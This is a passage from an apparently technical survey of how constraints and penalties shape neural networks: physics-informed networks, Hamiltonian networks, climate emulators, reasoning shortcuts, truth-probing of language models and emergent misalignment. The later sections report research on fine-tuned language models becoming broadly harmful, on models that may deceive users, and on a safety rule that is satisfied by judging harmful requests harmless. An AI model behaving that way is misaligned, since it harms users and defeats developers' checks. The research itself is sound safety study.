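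Papastathopoulos-Katsaros, Stavrianidi and Liu (2025), in *Improving physics-informed neural network extrapolation via transfer learning and adaptive activation functions*, measured the error beyond that region. They trained networks on three equations for times from 0 to 0.5 and tested them from 0.8 to 1. They then used a more flexible activation function (the non-linear function inside each unit) in the last layer and retrained that layer on 80 collocation points with large residuals, taken from times between 0.5 and 0.8. The table gives relative errors on the test period. The Korteweg–de Vries equation describes waves in shallow water.

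| Equation | Standard network | Retraining only | New activation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allen–Cahn | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Korteweg–de Vries | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Burgers | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.06 |

The two changes together reduced the error by about 40% on average. Retraining alone reduced it by 11% to 15%, so the new activation function contributed more than the extra training on the physical law. Retraining also extended the collocation points up to the start of the test period, which shortened the extrapolation.

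An easier remedy for these three equations would have been to place collocation points over the whole period from 0 to 1, since the points need no measurements. Extrapolation in time matters when nobody knows in advance how far ahead the network will have to predict. Even then, the study doesn't show whether the physical penalty helps, because it doesn't include a network trained without the penalty for comparison.

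New settings of an equation cause similar trouble. In *Learning Physics from an Imperfect Ancestor*, Mousavi, Kadeethum and colleagues (2026) trained neural operators on physical laws over a range of settings, then tested them outside that range. For Burgers' equation, they doubled the maximum domain length and halved the minimum viscosity. For Allen–Cahn, they used settings close to the point where the only solution is zero. The third problem was the flow in a square box whose sliding lid drags the fluid round. Its setting is the Reynolds number, which measures the strength of the fluid's momentum relative to its viscosity. They trained at Reynolds numbers up to 800 and tested at 3,200.

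| Problem | Operator, training range | Operator, new setting | New network, law only | New network, guided by the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burgers | 0.003 | 0.12 | 0.41 | 0.021 |
| Allen–Cahn | 0.0015 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.0037 |
| Box with sliding lid | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.98 | 0.066 |

These are again relative errors. (For Allen–Cahn, the paper's text gives the operator's accuracy at the new setting as 32%, which would be an error of 0.68.) Even though the operators learned from the law, their errors rose to between two and several hundred times their original size.

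The last two columns come from fresh networks trained at the new setting. Most of those trained on the law alone failed badly, so moving the collocation points to the new conditions is not always enough. The guided networks were trained on the law plus a penalty for differing from the operator's rough prediction. Mousavi and colleagues reduced this penalty to zero before training ended, so that training on the law alone could correct the operator's errors.

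### Small residuals at the wrong solution

The unguided networks failed even though they nearly satisfied the equations. For the Allen–Cahn equation, all five runs returned a field that was almost zero everywhere. Zero is an exact solution, but the one Mousavi and colleagues wanted peaks at 0.453. More collocation points or more precise arithmetic could not have exposed the mistake, because the zero solution has zero residual everywhere.

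The results for the box with the sliding lid are less clear. The table includes a third version, guided by an operator that had not gone through the full method's step-by-step extrapolation.

| Version | Mean residual | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Law only | 0.000029 | 2% |
| Guided by the unprepared operator | 0.000013 | 27% |
| Full method | 0.0000063 | 93% |

Mousavi and colleagues describe the residuals as comparable and conclude that the networks had settled on the wrong flow. The residuals rank the versions correctly, and the lowest is nearly five times smaller than the highest. But all three are small, and an engineer without a reference solution would have no obvious reason to reject the second version. A network can also get the right answer without guidance from an operator. Mousavi and colleagues cite an earlier and larger network, PirateNet, that reached an error of 0.042 on the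 same flow, compared with 0.066 for their own.

Theory helps to explain when a small residual does guarantee a small error. Take the convection equation again, and let e be the network's output minus the true solution. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

e_t + b·e_x = f

where f is the residual. For someone drifting along with the current, the error therefore changes at the rate f, so

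largest error at time t ≤ largest error at the start + t × largest residual

In the earlier example of a wave that moves at speed 29.9 instead of 30, the residual is at most 0.1. The formula therefore gives an upper bound on the error of 0.1 at t = 1, which is almost exactly the actual error, and of 3.1 at t = 31, when the actual error is as large as 2.

This guarantee holds only if the law is right, the starting error is small, and the residual is small everywhere up to time t, including between the collocation points. Beyond the last collocation point, nothing limits f, so the formula gives no protection unless someone computes the residual there. The equation must also have only one solution for the given conditions, so no such bound can exist for the Allen–Cahn problem, where the zero function has zero residual and an error of 100%.

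The theorem by Doumèche and colleagues on weight decay likewise applies to the region from which training draws its points. Wei and colleagues prove a result about NOVA's training. After K steps of gradient descent,

smallest squared gradient so far ≤ 2 × (starting loss − lowest possible loss) / (step size × K)

This supports their decision to stop early, because the gradient of the loss must become small at some point during training. Their analysis assumes that the loss is smooth and the step size is small enough. The inequality limits the gradient but doesn't directly limit the error in a new case.

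Statistical theory is not much more help, because its standard guarantees assume that the training and test examples come from the same distribution, and a shift violates that assumption.

### Why Hamiltonian networks extrapolate well

Even when a physics-based network clearly does better, the physical law it is named after may not be the reason. Hamiltonian networks, which Greydanus and colleagues introduced in 2019, are an example. They predict how mechanical systems such as pendulums and springs move.

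An ordinary network for this task, a neural ODE, takes the positions q and momenta p and directly predicts how fast each of them changes. A Hamiltonian network instead outputs one number, H, which plays the role of the system's energy. The software differentiates H to get the motion:

dq/dt = ∂H/∂p, dp/dt = −∂H/∂q

The rate of change of H along the path is then

∂H/∂q × ∂H/∂p − ∂H/∂p × ∂H/∂q = 0

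The network therefore conserves H whatever its parameters are, apart from small numerical errors. Hamiltonian networks often predict motion over long periods much better than neural ODEs, and many researchers attributed this to energy conservation.

*Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2022) tested this explanation on simulated pendulums. The networks predicted motions 20 times as long as those in training. Hamiltonian networks were more accurate, but they conserved the true energy no better than neural ODEs with the same prediction error. In both kinds, the energy error grew roughly in proportion to time.

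The network conserves its own learned energy function, H, which may not be the true energy. Suppose a spring has energy (q² + p²)/2 and the network has learned (q² + 1.1p²)/2. Starting from q = 1 and p = 0, both formulas give 0.5. When the simulated spring passes through q = 0, H is still 0.5, so p² is 0.909 and the true energy is 0.455, about 9% lower than at the start.

Gruver and colleagues next tested symplectic structure, the wider mathematical structure that the Hamiltonian equations impose. Among other things, it means that a group of possible states keeps the same total volume as it moves. They trained neural ODEs with a penalty for breaking this structure, but even with the best weight for the penalty, long predictions barely improved.

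The ingredient that mattered was simpler. Many Hamiltonian networks split H into kinetic and potential energy, which fixes the relationship between momentum and velocity. Such a network doesn't have to learn that position changes at a rate equal to velocity, because its structure already says so. It only has to learn the acceleration. When Gruver and colleagues gave neural ODEs the same structure,

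dq/dt = v, dv/dt = network's output

their accuracy came close to that of Hamiltonian networks. Hamiltonian networks without this structure did significantly worse. Removing the ingredient from one method and adding it to the other makes the result much more convincing than either test would on its own.

Hamiltonian networks kept an advantage for pendulums described by joint angles. In those coordinates, the formula for the energy is much shorter than the formulas for the accelerations, so it is easier to learn. The advantage disappeared for spring pendulums described by x and y coordinates. Plain neural ODEs beat both alternatives on two other systems, a magnetic pendulum and a rotor.

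Enforcing energy conservation can also hurt performance. Motors and friction change a robot's energy, and Hamiltonian networks did worse than plain neural ODEs on every simulated robot in the tests. Neural ODEs that learned only the acceleration did best. The physical constraint that helped was the definition of velocity as the rate of change of position, which these networks enforced as a hard constraint.

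### Changing the inputs so that the shift shrinks

Physical knowledge can also help before the network makes any prediction. Warm air can hold more water vapour than cold air, by roughly 7% for each degree. Suppose air in a cold climate can hold at most 12 grams of vapour per kilogram and contains 9. After 8 degrees of warming it can hold about 20.6 grams, and a similar patch of air might contain 15.5. Training data from the cold climate may not include a value that high, but the relative humidity is 75% in both cases.

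In *Climate-Invariant Machine Learning*, Beucler and colleagues applied this idea to three inputs of a cloud emulator. They replaced the amount of vapour with relative humidity, and temperature with the buoyancy of a rising plume of air. They also took the heat carried away by evaporation and divided it by a measure of how dry the air near the surface is. The distributions of the new inputs change far less as the climate warms. They did not change the output variables or constrain them with a conservation law.

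The next table gives mean squared errors for a simulated, ocean-covered planet. The last column gives the error of the same kind of model trained in the warm climate.

| Model and inputs | Cold climate, where it trained | 8 degrees warmer | Trained in the warm climate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, original inputs | 287 | 759 | 642 |
| Linear regression, new inputs | 294 | 671 | 650 |
| Neural network, original inputs | 172 | 2,167 | 363 |
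| Neural network, new inputs | 168 | 422 | 354 |

With the original inputs, the network's error in the warm climate was six times that of a network trained there. The new inputs brought it close to the second network's error, and within about 25% of it in the tropics, where the surface was warmer than anything in the training data. By comparison, conservation constraints reduced the error by at most 26% in the 2019 study of a planet 4 degrees warmer. The two experiments differ in several ways, but the new inputs reduced the error by much more than the constraints did.

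Linear regression beat the original network by a wide margin in the warm climate, so the improvement is fivefold over the original network but less than twofold over linear regression. Linear regression also lost little accuracy because of the shift itself (759 against 642), but it was inaccurate in both climates, so a small loss under a shift doesn't show that a model is good.

The new inputs were less successful under a different kind of shift. Beucler and colleagues took networks trained on the ocean planet and tested them on an equally cold planet with continents. The error was 1,098 with the original inputs and 297 with the new ones, but linear regression achieved 242. The network beat linear regression, with an error of 224, only after they added standard regularisation methods such as dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. One likely reason the new inputs were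 less successful is that evaporation over land doesn't follow the relationship used to adjust one of them.

Choosing such inputs takes expertise and a lot of trial and error. Liu and O'Gorman (2025), in *CERA*, had a network find them instead. One part of CERA, the encoder, converts the temperature and water content at each height into a new set of numbers. A second part tries to reconstruct the original inputs from these numbers, and a third predicts what the clouds do. Training minimises

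(1 − λ₁ − λ₂) × reconstruction error + λ₁ × prediction error + λ₂ × distance between climates

The last term compares the distributions of the encoded numbers from today's climate and from a climate 4 degrees warmer, and is small when they match. It needs inputs from the warmer climate but not the correct answers for them, since the only correct answers used are from today's climate.

This term has a trivial solution, like the zero function in the convection example. If the encoder gives every input the same code, the two climates match perfectly but the code is useless. The reconstruction error penalises this. Liu and O'Gorman also looked for the largest λ₂ that still kept the codes well spread out.

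The accuracy measure is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average. The scores are averages over the outputs, with five random starts for each method.

| Method | Today's climate | 4 degrees warmer |
|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Relative humidity and buoyancy | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| CERA | 0.75 | 0.53 |

Without the term that compares climates, CERA still did better than the original inputs, but it did less well than the full version and its results varied more between random starts. CERA's lead over the expert-designed inputs also depended on which outputs were predicted. When Liu and O'Gorman changed the outputs to match those of the earlier study, the two methods did about equally well in the warmer climate.

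CERA contains no physical law, so this is evidence that a model can work in a new climate without one. However, its training includes inputs from the warmer climate, an advantage the others lack. This is reasonable for climate change, since conventional models can simulate those inputs, but it would not help with a shift nobody expected.

Matching the inputs also doesn't guarantee that the same inputs lead to the same outcomes in both climates. CERA was noticeably less accurate in the lowest part of the tropical atmosphere. It predicted fairly heavy rain (40 to 300 millimetres a day) too rarely, although it reproduced the most extreme rain well. Liu and O'Gorman tested CERA only on stored simulation data. The next step is to run it inside a climate model, where its errors would feed back into its own inputs.

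## Checking that the model means what the rule means

Physical laws such as the conservation of energy concern quantities that instruments can measure. A semantic constraint, a logical rule about what a model's outputs mean, often concerns things that only the network detects, such as a pedestrian in a photograph. The rule works as intended only if the "pedestrian" output responds to pedestrians and nothing else. Researchers use the term "grounding" for this link between a named concept and what it refers to, but a network can obey a rule perfectly without it.

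### A car that confuses pedestrians with red lights

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026) use the example of a self-driving car to explain the problem in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*. A network predicts whether each camera image shows a red light and whether it shows a pedestrian. Under a fixed rule, the car stops if the network predicts either one and otherwise goes. The training images are labelled only with the correct decision, stop or go, because paying people to label every object is expensive.

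Suppose the network outputs "red light" whenever an image contains a red light or a pedestrian, and never outputs "pedestrian". The car still stops whenever it should, so the rule holds on every image and training does not correct the mistake. This is a reasoning shortcut, in which the network satisfies every rule and label but gives its concepts the wrong meanings. More data of the same kind would not remove it, even if the data covered every combination of lights and pedestrians.

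The error shows when engineers reuse the network with a rule that treats the two concepts differently. In *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023) imagine an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency. The network reports a person in the road as a red light, so the ambulance drives on. Formal verification would not catch this, because a proof that the vehicle stops whenever the "pedestrian" output is on does not show that the output is on whenever a person is in the road.

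The 2023 paper also gives a formula for counting shortcuts. With two concepts, there are four possible situations: an empty road, only a red light, only a pedestrian, or both. The network must report the empty road correctly, because only that report leads to "go". It can report each of the other three situations as any of those three, since they all lead to "stop". So there are 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to get every decision right, only one of which is intended. In general, a group of M situations that share a decision multiplies the count by M to the power M.

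A shortcut does no harm if people only need correct decisions under the original rule and in similar conditions. It matters if they also want to explain the decisions, verify the model or apply a new rule, which are the main reasons for using named concepts.

### When the rules leave only one meaning

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) ask in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* when a set of rules leaves only one possible grounding. Their simplest example has four network outputs, which should mean 0, 1, 2 and 3 in that order. Each label belongs to exactly one output. One rule requires the labels of the first and fourth outputs to add up to 3, and a second rule requires the same of the second and third outputs.

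The first output can take any of the four labels, and its label fixes that of the fourth. Two labels remain for the second output, and the third takes whatever is left. This gives 4 × 2 = 8 valid assignments:

- 0, 1, 2, 3 (the intended one) and 0, 2, 1, 3
- 1, 0, 3, 2 and 1, 3, 0, 2
- 2, 0, 3, 1 and 2, 3, 0, 1
- 3, 1, 2, 0 and 3, 2, 1, 0

If someone now confirms that the second output means 1, the third must mean 2. The first and fourth can still mean 0 and 3 in either order, so two assignments remain. (The paper's opening example gives four, which is correct only if labels may repeat. Its later worked examples give two.) Confirming the label of the first or fourth output leaves only one assignment. A single label could not have been enough, because it has only four possible values and there are eight assignments to distinguish.

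A simple test is to swap two labels in a valid assignment. If the result is also valid, the rules have not fixed the meanings, and the example fails because 1 and 2 can be swapped in this way. Rules that pass the test can still allow more than one meaning. For example, three outputs might be meant to stand for 0, 1 and 2, with the rule that each is one more than the output before it, counting 0 as the number after 2. Swapping any two labels breaks the rule, but 1, 2, 0 and 2, 0, 1 satisfy it as well as 0, 1, 2 does. Takemura and colleagues leave open which simple conditions would guarantee a single meaning.

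They also prove that deciding whether a set of rules is free of shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast for every set. One alternative assignment is enough to show that shortcuts exist, but showing that there are none means ruling out every alternative. Counting the shortcuts is #P-complete, like the weighted model counting behind semantic loss, and finding the smallest repair from a list of possible ones is NP-hard.

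In practice, the check can still be quick. Takemura and colleagues ran it on eight standard tasks with up to 21 outputs, using a logic solver that stopped after finding 10,000 alternatives, and it took about half a second or less. Requiring each label to belong to exactly one output removed every shortcut in two of the digit tasks and left one in each of the other two. It left thousands in the two shape tasks and at least 10,000 in the two driving tasks. The shape and driving counts are upper limits for the real tasks, because the solver was given only two to eight made-up examples of each.

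Takemura and colleagues then repaired the rules by confirming one label at a time, without requiring labels to be unique. One or two confirmed labels were enough for the digit tasks. One driving task needed 21, one for every output, so the rules added nothing to the labels. The other driving task still had shortcuts after 100 rounds, which is puzzling because it also has 21 outputs, and confirming all of them leaves only one assignment.

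Arithmetic rules can be much better at making a network learn the intended meanings. Suppose one network reads each handwritten digit separately and the training data give only the sums of pairs. A theorem by Wang and colleagues, reviewed in a survey by Marconato and colleagues, shows that accurate sums then lead to accurate digits, because 0 + 0, 1 + 1, 2 + 2 and so on all have different sums. The guarantee is loose, since the error in the digits can be as large as a constant times the square root of the error in the sums. The theorem fails if the labels show only whether two binary digits differ, because a network that swaps 0 and 1 throughout still gets every label right.

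### Rules satisfied emptily

A model can satisfy any rule of the form "if P, then Q" by denying P, as in the earlier example of the daffodil. Consider the safety rule "if the request is harmful, refuse". Suppose that for some request a model gives "harmful" a probability h of 0.6 and "refuse" a probability r of 0.3. Semantic loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the rule holds, is then

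L = −ln(1 − h + h·r) = −ln 0.58 = 0.545

and its gradients are

- for h: (1 − r) / 0.58 = +1.21
- for r: −h / 0.58 = −1.03

Gradient descent pushes h down slightly harder than it pushes r up, so the penalty trains the model to judge the request harmless at least as much as it trains the model to refuse. This happens whenever h + r is less than 1, which includes every request that the model would probably answer and does not firmly recognise as harmful.

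Both routes can lead to almost perfect compliance with the rule. If h falls to 0.05 and r stays at 0.3, the rule holds with probability 0.965. If r rises to 0.95 and h stays at 0.6, the probability is 0.97. A developer who monitors only whether the rule holds cannot tell these models apart, although the first usually answers the harmful request. If other parts of training reward helpful answers, refusing reduces that reward, while misjudging the request may not.

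A hard constraint has the same gap, because it can guarantee that the model refuses any request it classifies as harmful, but not that it recognises every harmful request. As in the daffodil example, the remedy is to supply a known fact. If someone labels the request as harmful, gradient descent raises both the predicted probability of harm and the probability of refusal.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe the same failure with handwritten digits in *Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*. They removed the labels from every 6 in the training set and instead supplied the rule that if an image looks like a 9 when turned upside down, it is a 6. Existing methods, including DL2, tended to satisfy the rule by no longer recognising upside-down images as 9s.

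Takemura and Inoue (2026) measured this on a similar task in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*. The table shows some of their results, in per cent. The second column gives the share of sixes in the test set that the network did not read as nines when they were turned upside down.

| Method | Turned sixes not read as nines | Sixes recognised | Accuracy on all digits |
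|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 33.0 | 0.0 | 88.4 |
| Semantic loss | 100.0 | 0.0 | 76.1 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 99.6 | 7.8 | 60.5 |
| Method of Li and colleagues | 96.9 | 0.0 | 83.5 |
| Method of Takemura and Inoue | 77.7 | 92.3 | 96.7 |
| DeepStochLog | 35.0 | 97.7 | 97.0 |

Without the rule, the network read 67% of the upside-down sixes as nines, and the rule relies on that misreading as its clue. Training with semantic loss reduced this to zero. The rule then held for every six, but the network recognised none of them and had lost the ability it needed to learn them. Its overall accuracy also fell by 12 percentage points. Nines make up about a tenth of the test set, so the network may have stopped recognising ordinary nines too, though the paper does not report its accuracy on them.

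Li and colleagues had proposed a remedy that learns, for each image, how much weight to give each of the two ways of satisfying the rule, "the turned image is not a 9" and "the image is a 6". They reported 98.8% accuracy, about as good as training with all the labels. When Takemura and Inoue tested the method, it recognised no sixes. They trained every method for only five passes over the data, which may have been too few for this one, but the two results differ too much for anyone to rely on the remedy without testing it.

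Their own method ties each network output to one logical statement, and they credit this link for its success, but the evidence is mixed. NeurASP, which has the same kind of link, recognised no sixes, and DeepStochLog did best without it. Their penalty also uses Łukasiewicz arithmetic, which pushes equally hard on both halves of an "if" rule, so the formula doesn't favour the intended way of satisfying the rule. When they hid the nines instead of the sixes, their method recognised 65.6% of them. On USPS, another collection of handwritten digits, it recognised 42.4% of hidden sixes and 19.4% of hidden nines.

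### Looking for truth inside a language model

The same problem arises in language models when the concept is truth. A model may repeat a common misconception, or deceive its user, even though its internal state contains the right answer. Researchers would like to read that answer directly, but they can only label what they themselves know, which may differ from what the model knows. In 2022 Burns and colleagues proposed Contrast-Consistent Search, which replaces labels with the logical rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true or both be false.

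It works as follows:

1. Take a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and make two texts by adding "Yes" to one copy and "No" to the other.
2. Run both texts through the model and record its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers.
3. Standardise the "Yes" and "No" activations separately, which removes most of the difference due to the added word itself.
4. Train a probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations, to give each text a probability of being true.

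If the two probabilities are p₊ and p₋, the probe minimises the sum over all questions of

[p₊ − (1 − p₋)]² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to 1, and the second penalises the uninformative answer of 0.5 for both. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. Burns and colleagues argued that few features inside a model other than its knowledge would satisfy this condition.

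Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023) that every yes-or-no feature of the questions satisfies it. Let h be any such feature, such as whether the question has an even number of letters, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. Set p₊ = h and p₋ = 1 − h. The first term is then [h − h]² = 0, and the second is zero because one of the two probabilities is always zero. The probe therefore has zero loss even though its output doesn't depend on the correct answer to the question. For 100 questions, there are 2¹⁰⁰ sets of answers with zero loss.

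Their other theorem covers imperfect probes. If a probe disagrees with any chosen feature on some examples, replacing each probability p with 1 − p on those examples gives a new probe that follows the feature and has the same loss. The losses are equal only after a small correction to the loss formula, because the original slightly favours low probabilities. For example, flipping 0.9 and 0.2 to 0.1 and 0.8 would reduce the original loss from 0.05 to 0.02.

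These proofs show that wrong probes exist, but not that training finds them, and a simple probe can only pick up features that are easy to read from the activations. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments, mainly on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. The task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and they trained each kind of probe from 50 random starts.

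With ordinary prompts, the probes were accurate. The researchers then added either "Banana" or "Shed", chosen at random, to the end of each prompt. Accuracy on the reviews fell to 50%, which is chance, and many of the Contrast-Consistent Search probes identified the added word 100% of the time. In a more realistic test, the prompt described an expert called Alice whose answers everyone copies, and gave a randomly chosen opinion from Alice on each review. The probes learned Alice's opinion instead of the review's. In another test, which involved sorting texts by topic, the prompt described only Alice's general views. Almost half of the probes still learned Alice's answers for the texts that those views affected.

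The Alice prompt may have contributed to this result by telling the model that everybody agrees with Alice, but that cannot explain the results for "Banana" and "Shed". Such an effect would also support the wider worry of Farquhar and colleagues that a language model represents what many characters would say, and a consistency rule cannot pick out the model's own knowledge. Adding more rules, such as the implications that Calanzone and colleagues used, would rule out many arbitrary features, but not a character whose mistaken opinions are consistent with one another.

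The rule may have contributed little even when the method succeeded. Farquhar and colleagues cite a calculation by Emmons that a standard technique, which finds the direction in which the paired activations differ most, is 97–98% as effective as the method in Burns and colleagues' experiments. Farquhar and colleagues' own results largely agree. On this view, the probe finds whatever is most prominent in the activations, which with ordinary prompts is often the right answer. An easy test for any similar method is to add an irrelevant but prominent feature and see whether the probe tracks it.

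### Adding tasks and examples

The easiest remedy for wrong grounding is often to choose training examples that distinguish the concepts. Suppose a network classifies each digit image separately and is trained on only two labelled sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. Ten ordered pairs of digits add up to 9 and six add up to 5, so 60 groundings fit the data. Adding 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 leaves only the correct grounding, without requiring labels for individual digits.

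Another option is to train the network on several tasks that use the same concepts. If each example is also labelled with whether the first digit is larger than the second, 15 of the 60 groundings remain. If the extra label is the product instead, four remain. Marconato and colleagues write in their survey that the sum and product together leave only the intended grounding, but this is a mistake, because exchanging 4 and 5, or 2 and 3, changes neither the sum nor the product. Training on all three tasks leaves only one grounding.

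Adding a well-chosen task can rule out most of the unintended interpretations. In the driving example, including the ambulance's decisions in the training data reduces the 27 ways of getting every decision right to four, because a red light alone no longer has the same effect as a pedestrian. Three of the four are still unintended, but they only confuse "pedestrian" with "pedestrian and red light", which doesn't change either vehicle's decisions. This approach requires someone to collect correct decisions for every task, including emergencies with people in the road.

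Even when the data leave only one possible grounding, training may not find it. Takemura and Inoue trained several systems on the digits 0 to 4 with four kinds of sum: 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. These sums determine the meanings of 0 and 1 but leave three possible groundings for the other digits. Adding 0 + 2 leaves only one. The largest training set also included 0 + 3 and 0 + 4. The table gives the percentage of digits that each system classified correctly.

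| System | Four sums | With 0 + 2 | With 0 + 2, 0 + 3 and 0 + 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurASP | 41.1 | 97.4 | 99.3 |
| Method of Takemura and Inoue | 41.1 | 68.3 | 99.5 |
| Semantic loss | 19.1 | 19.1 | 27.1 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.1 |
| DeepProbLog | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Zeros and ones make up about 41% of these test digits, so the first two systems had apparently learned a shortcut that got 0 and 1 right and the other digits wrong. They escaped it as the examples improved. Takemura and Inoue describe the other systems as stuck in shortcuts too, but any system that obeyed the rules would score at least 41%. A network would score 19.1% by answering "0" to everything. These look like failures of training, which better rules cannot repair.

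### Labels, prototypes and uncertainty

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts themselves, so that the training objective penalises a network for reporting a pedestrian as a red light. In the worst case this requires labels for every combination of concepts, and 21 yes-or-no concepts have about 2.1 million combinations. Designers need fewer labels if the network processes each object separately, because a label for one object then helps with all the others. They can also use a large pretrained model to label the concepts, but such models make mistakes even about basic concepts.

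Prototypes need far fewer labels. The designer chooses a few labelled examples of each concept, and the network averages its internal representations of them. It then assigns a new image to the concept whose average is closest. Andolfi and Giunchiglia proved in 2025 that one labelled example per concept can remove as many shortcuts as full labelling if the concepts form separate clusters inside the network. Such clusters are plausible for digits but much less certain for a crowded street. According to the survey by Marconato and colleagues, labels and prototypes both worked on arithmetic and simple shapes, but neither removed every shortcut from a driving task with real dashcam images.

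Methods without extra labels are less reliable. For example, requiring the network to reconstruct the image from its reported concepts stops it from giving two different digits the same name, but the network can still swap their names. Reconstruction is also much harder for a whole street scene than for a digit.

If some shortcuts remain, the model can at least be made uncertain about the concepts they affect. Ordinary models tend to be as confident about badly grounded concepts as about well-grounded ones. A method called bears trains an ensemble of five to ten networks to make correct decisions while disagreeing about the concepts. One network may label every pedestrian as a red light while another does the reverse. Their average is then uncertain about both, but it remains confident about green lights, which every network must recognise to satisfy the rule. NeSyDM, a more recent method,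 captures this uncertainty with a single network and matches or beats bears at recognising concepts in unfamiliar conditions.

This uncertainty has to cover combinations of concepts. A single network that treats its outputs as independent usually cannot represent it, for the same reason that semantic loss pushed the network towards false confidence about the blurred dog or cat.

An uncertainty-aware model still has shortcuts, and an ambulance that is unsure whether it sees a person or a red light needs a separate instruction to stop. The uncertainty is most useful for deciding which concepts to label. In experiments that the survey reports, people corrected the grounding with fewer labels when they labelled the concepts that bears was least certain about than when they used the usual method, which relies on a single model's confidence.

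## Testing which penalties stop a language model from becoming broadly harmful

Emergent misalignment provides a repeatable test of whether a constraint prevents harm, because researchers can fine-tune a model on the same bad examples with and without the constraint. Several defences work well in these tests, but none encodes a physical law or a logical rule.

### Producing and measuring the effect

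Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on programming tasks in which each answer contained an undisclosed security hole. They had removed comments and variable names that hinted at the holes. The trained model gave some harmful answers to everyday questions, such as advice that would have led users to hurt themselves, while a copy trained on secure code did not.

Most later studies have kept that experiment's automated scoring, which rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

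The measured rate of misbehaviour depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that Betley and colleagues' best-known figure, 20%, comes from eight questions chosen afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. The choice of judge and thresholds matters too, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026). Its benchmark has about 400 prompts for each of eight behaviours, including deception, discrimination and flattery. It leaves out prompts on the subject of the fine-tuning data, because a model trained to give bad medical advice is only doing its task when it gives more. Across eight models and 13 datasets, models with almost the same overall rate sometimes misbehaved in quite different ways. Percentages from different studies are therefore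 not comparable, but methods can usefully be compared within one study.

### Why the harm spreads

Soligo and colleagues argued in 2026 that general harmfulness is easier for a model to learn than harmfulness on one subject. As Kaczér and colleagues summarise the argument, the general solution requires a smaller change to the model's parameters and is more stable.

A model with two adjustable numbers shows how this could work. Let g be its general harmfulness and m the extra harmfulness that applies only to medical questions. Its harmfulness is then g + m on medical questions and g on all others. Suppose that training on bad medical advice minimises

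(1 − g − m)²

Any g and m that add up to 1 fit the data perfectly, including the purely narrow solution g = 0, m = 1. But both have the same gradient, so gradient descent from zero raises them equally and stops at g = m = 0.5. Half of the harmfulness therefore spreads to subjects that aren't in the data. If g affects the answers more strongly than m, as Soligo and colleagues' findings suggest, more than half spreads.

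Varying the step size during training does not seem to be enough to find the narrow solution. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 32 billion parameters on risky financial advice, using several schedules that raised and lowered the step size. They found no run that fitted the data at least as well as another but was clearly better aligned on other subjects. They tested only one model and dataset in this way, and the schedules added no information about which solution was wanted.

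Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute other researchers' view that the effect comes from an "evil persona", a pattern inside the model that fine-tuning strengthens. They used the models' activations before any harmful training to measure how close each of 822 test prompts was to the training data. After training, the models gave more evil answers to the closer prompts. The rank correlation between distance and evilness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Each point in that comparison averages up to 20 prompts, so the answer to a single prompt is harder to predict. Rewriting the training data in another format, such as turning medical advice into code, roughly halved the effect.

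They also found that the internal direction associated with harm differs between datasets. The directions from medical and financial advice were similar, but the one from insecure code was almost unrelated to the medical one. Using the code direction to try to repair a model trained on bad medical advice made the model more harmful. A defence that blocks one fixed direction may therefore protect against some kinds of training data and not others. These findings don't refute Soligo and colleagues, since harm could be easier to learn in general form and still spread most strongly to similar prompts.

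### What a good defence has to achieve

Kaczér and colleagues judge a defence by four criteria:

1. The model stays harmless on unrelated subjects.
2. It still learns the narrow task, even when that task is to give bad answers.
3. It can still learn harmless new tasks.
4. Its answers remain coherent.

One reason for the second requirement is that some narrow tasks of this kind are legitimate. Schreiber and Goldstein give the example of a model that writes convincing but wrong medical advice to test students. The requirement also exposes any defence that works only by stopping the model from learning.

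### Five ways to intervene during training

The most complete comparison is by Kaczér and colleagues, who tested five kinds of defence on Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Their training sets covered insecure code and bad legal, medical and security advice, with 5,400 examples each. Only two of the five defences are penalties in the strict sense.

**Reference penalty.** The loss is

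cross-entropy + λ × D(new model, original model)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ. For each token it adds up p_new × ln(p_new / p_original) over the possible choices. Suppose that the original model gives a safe word a probability of 0.9 and a risky one 0.1, and the new model gives them 0.2 and 0.8. The divergence is 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1) = 1.36. It is zero if nothing has changed. Kaczér and colleagues computed it on the harmful training data itself, with λ = 0.1.

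The **feature-distance penalty**, called LDIFS, compares the two models' activations instead of their output probabilities. It adds to the training loss λ times the squared distance between the activations at every fifth layer.

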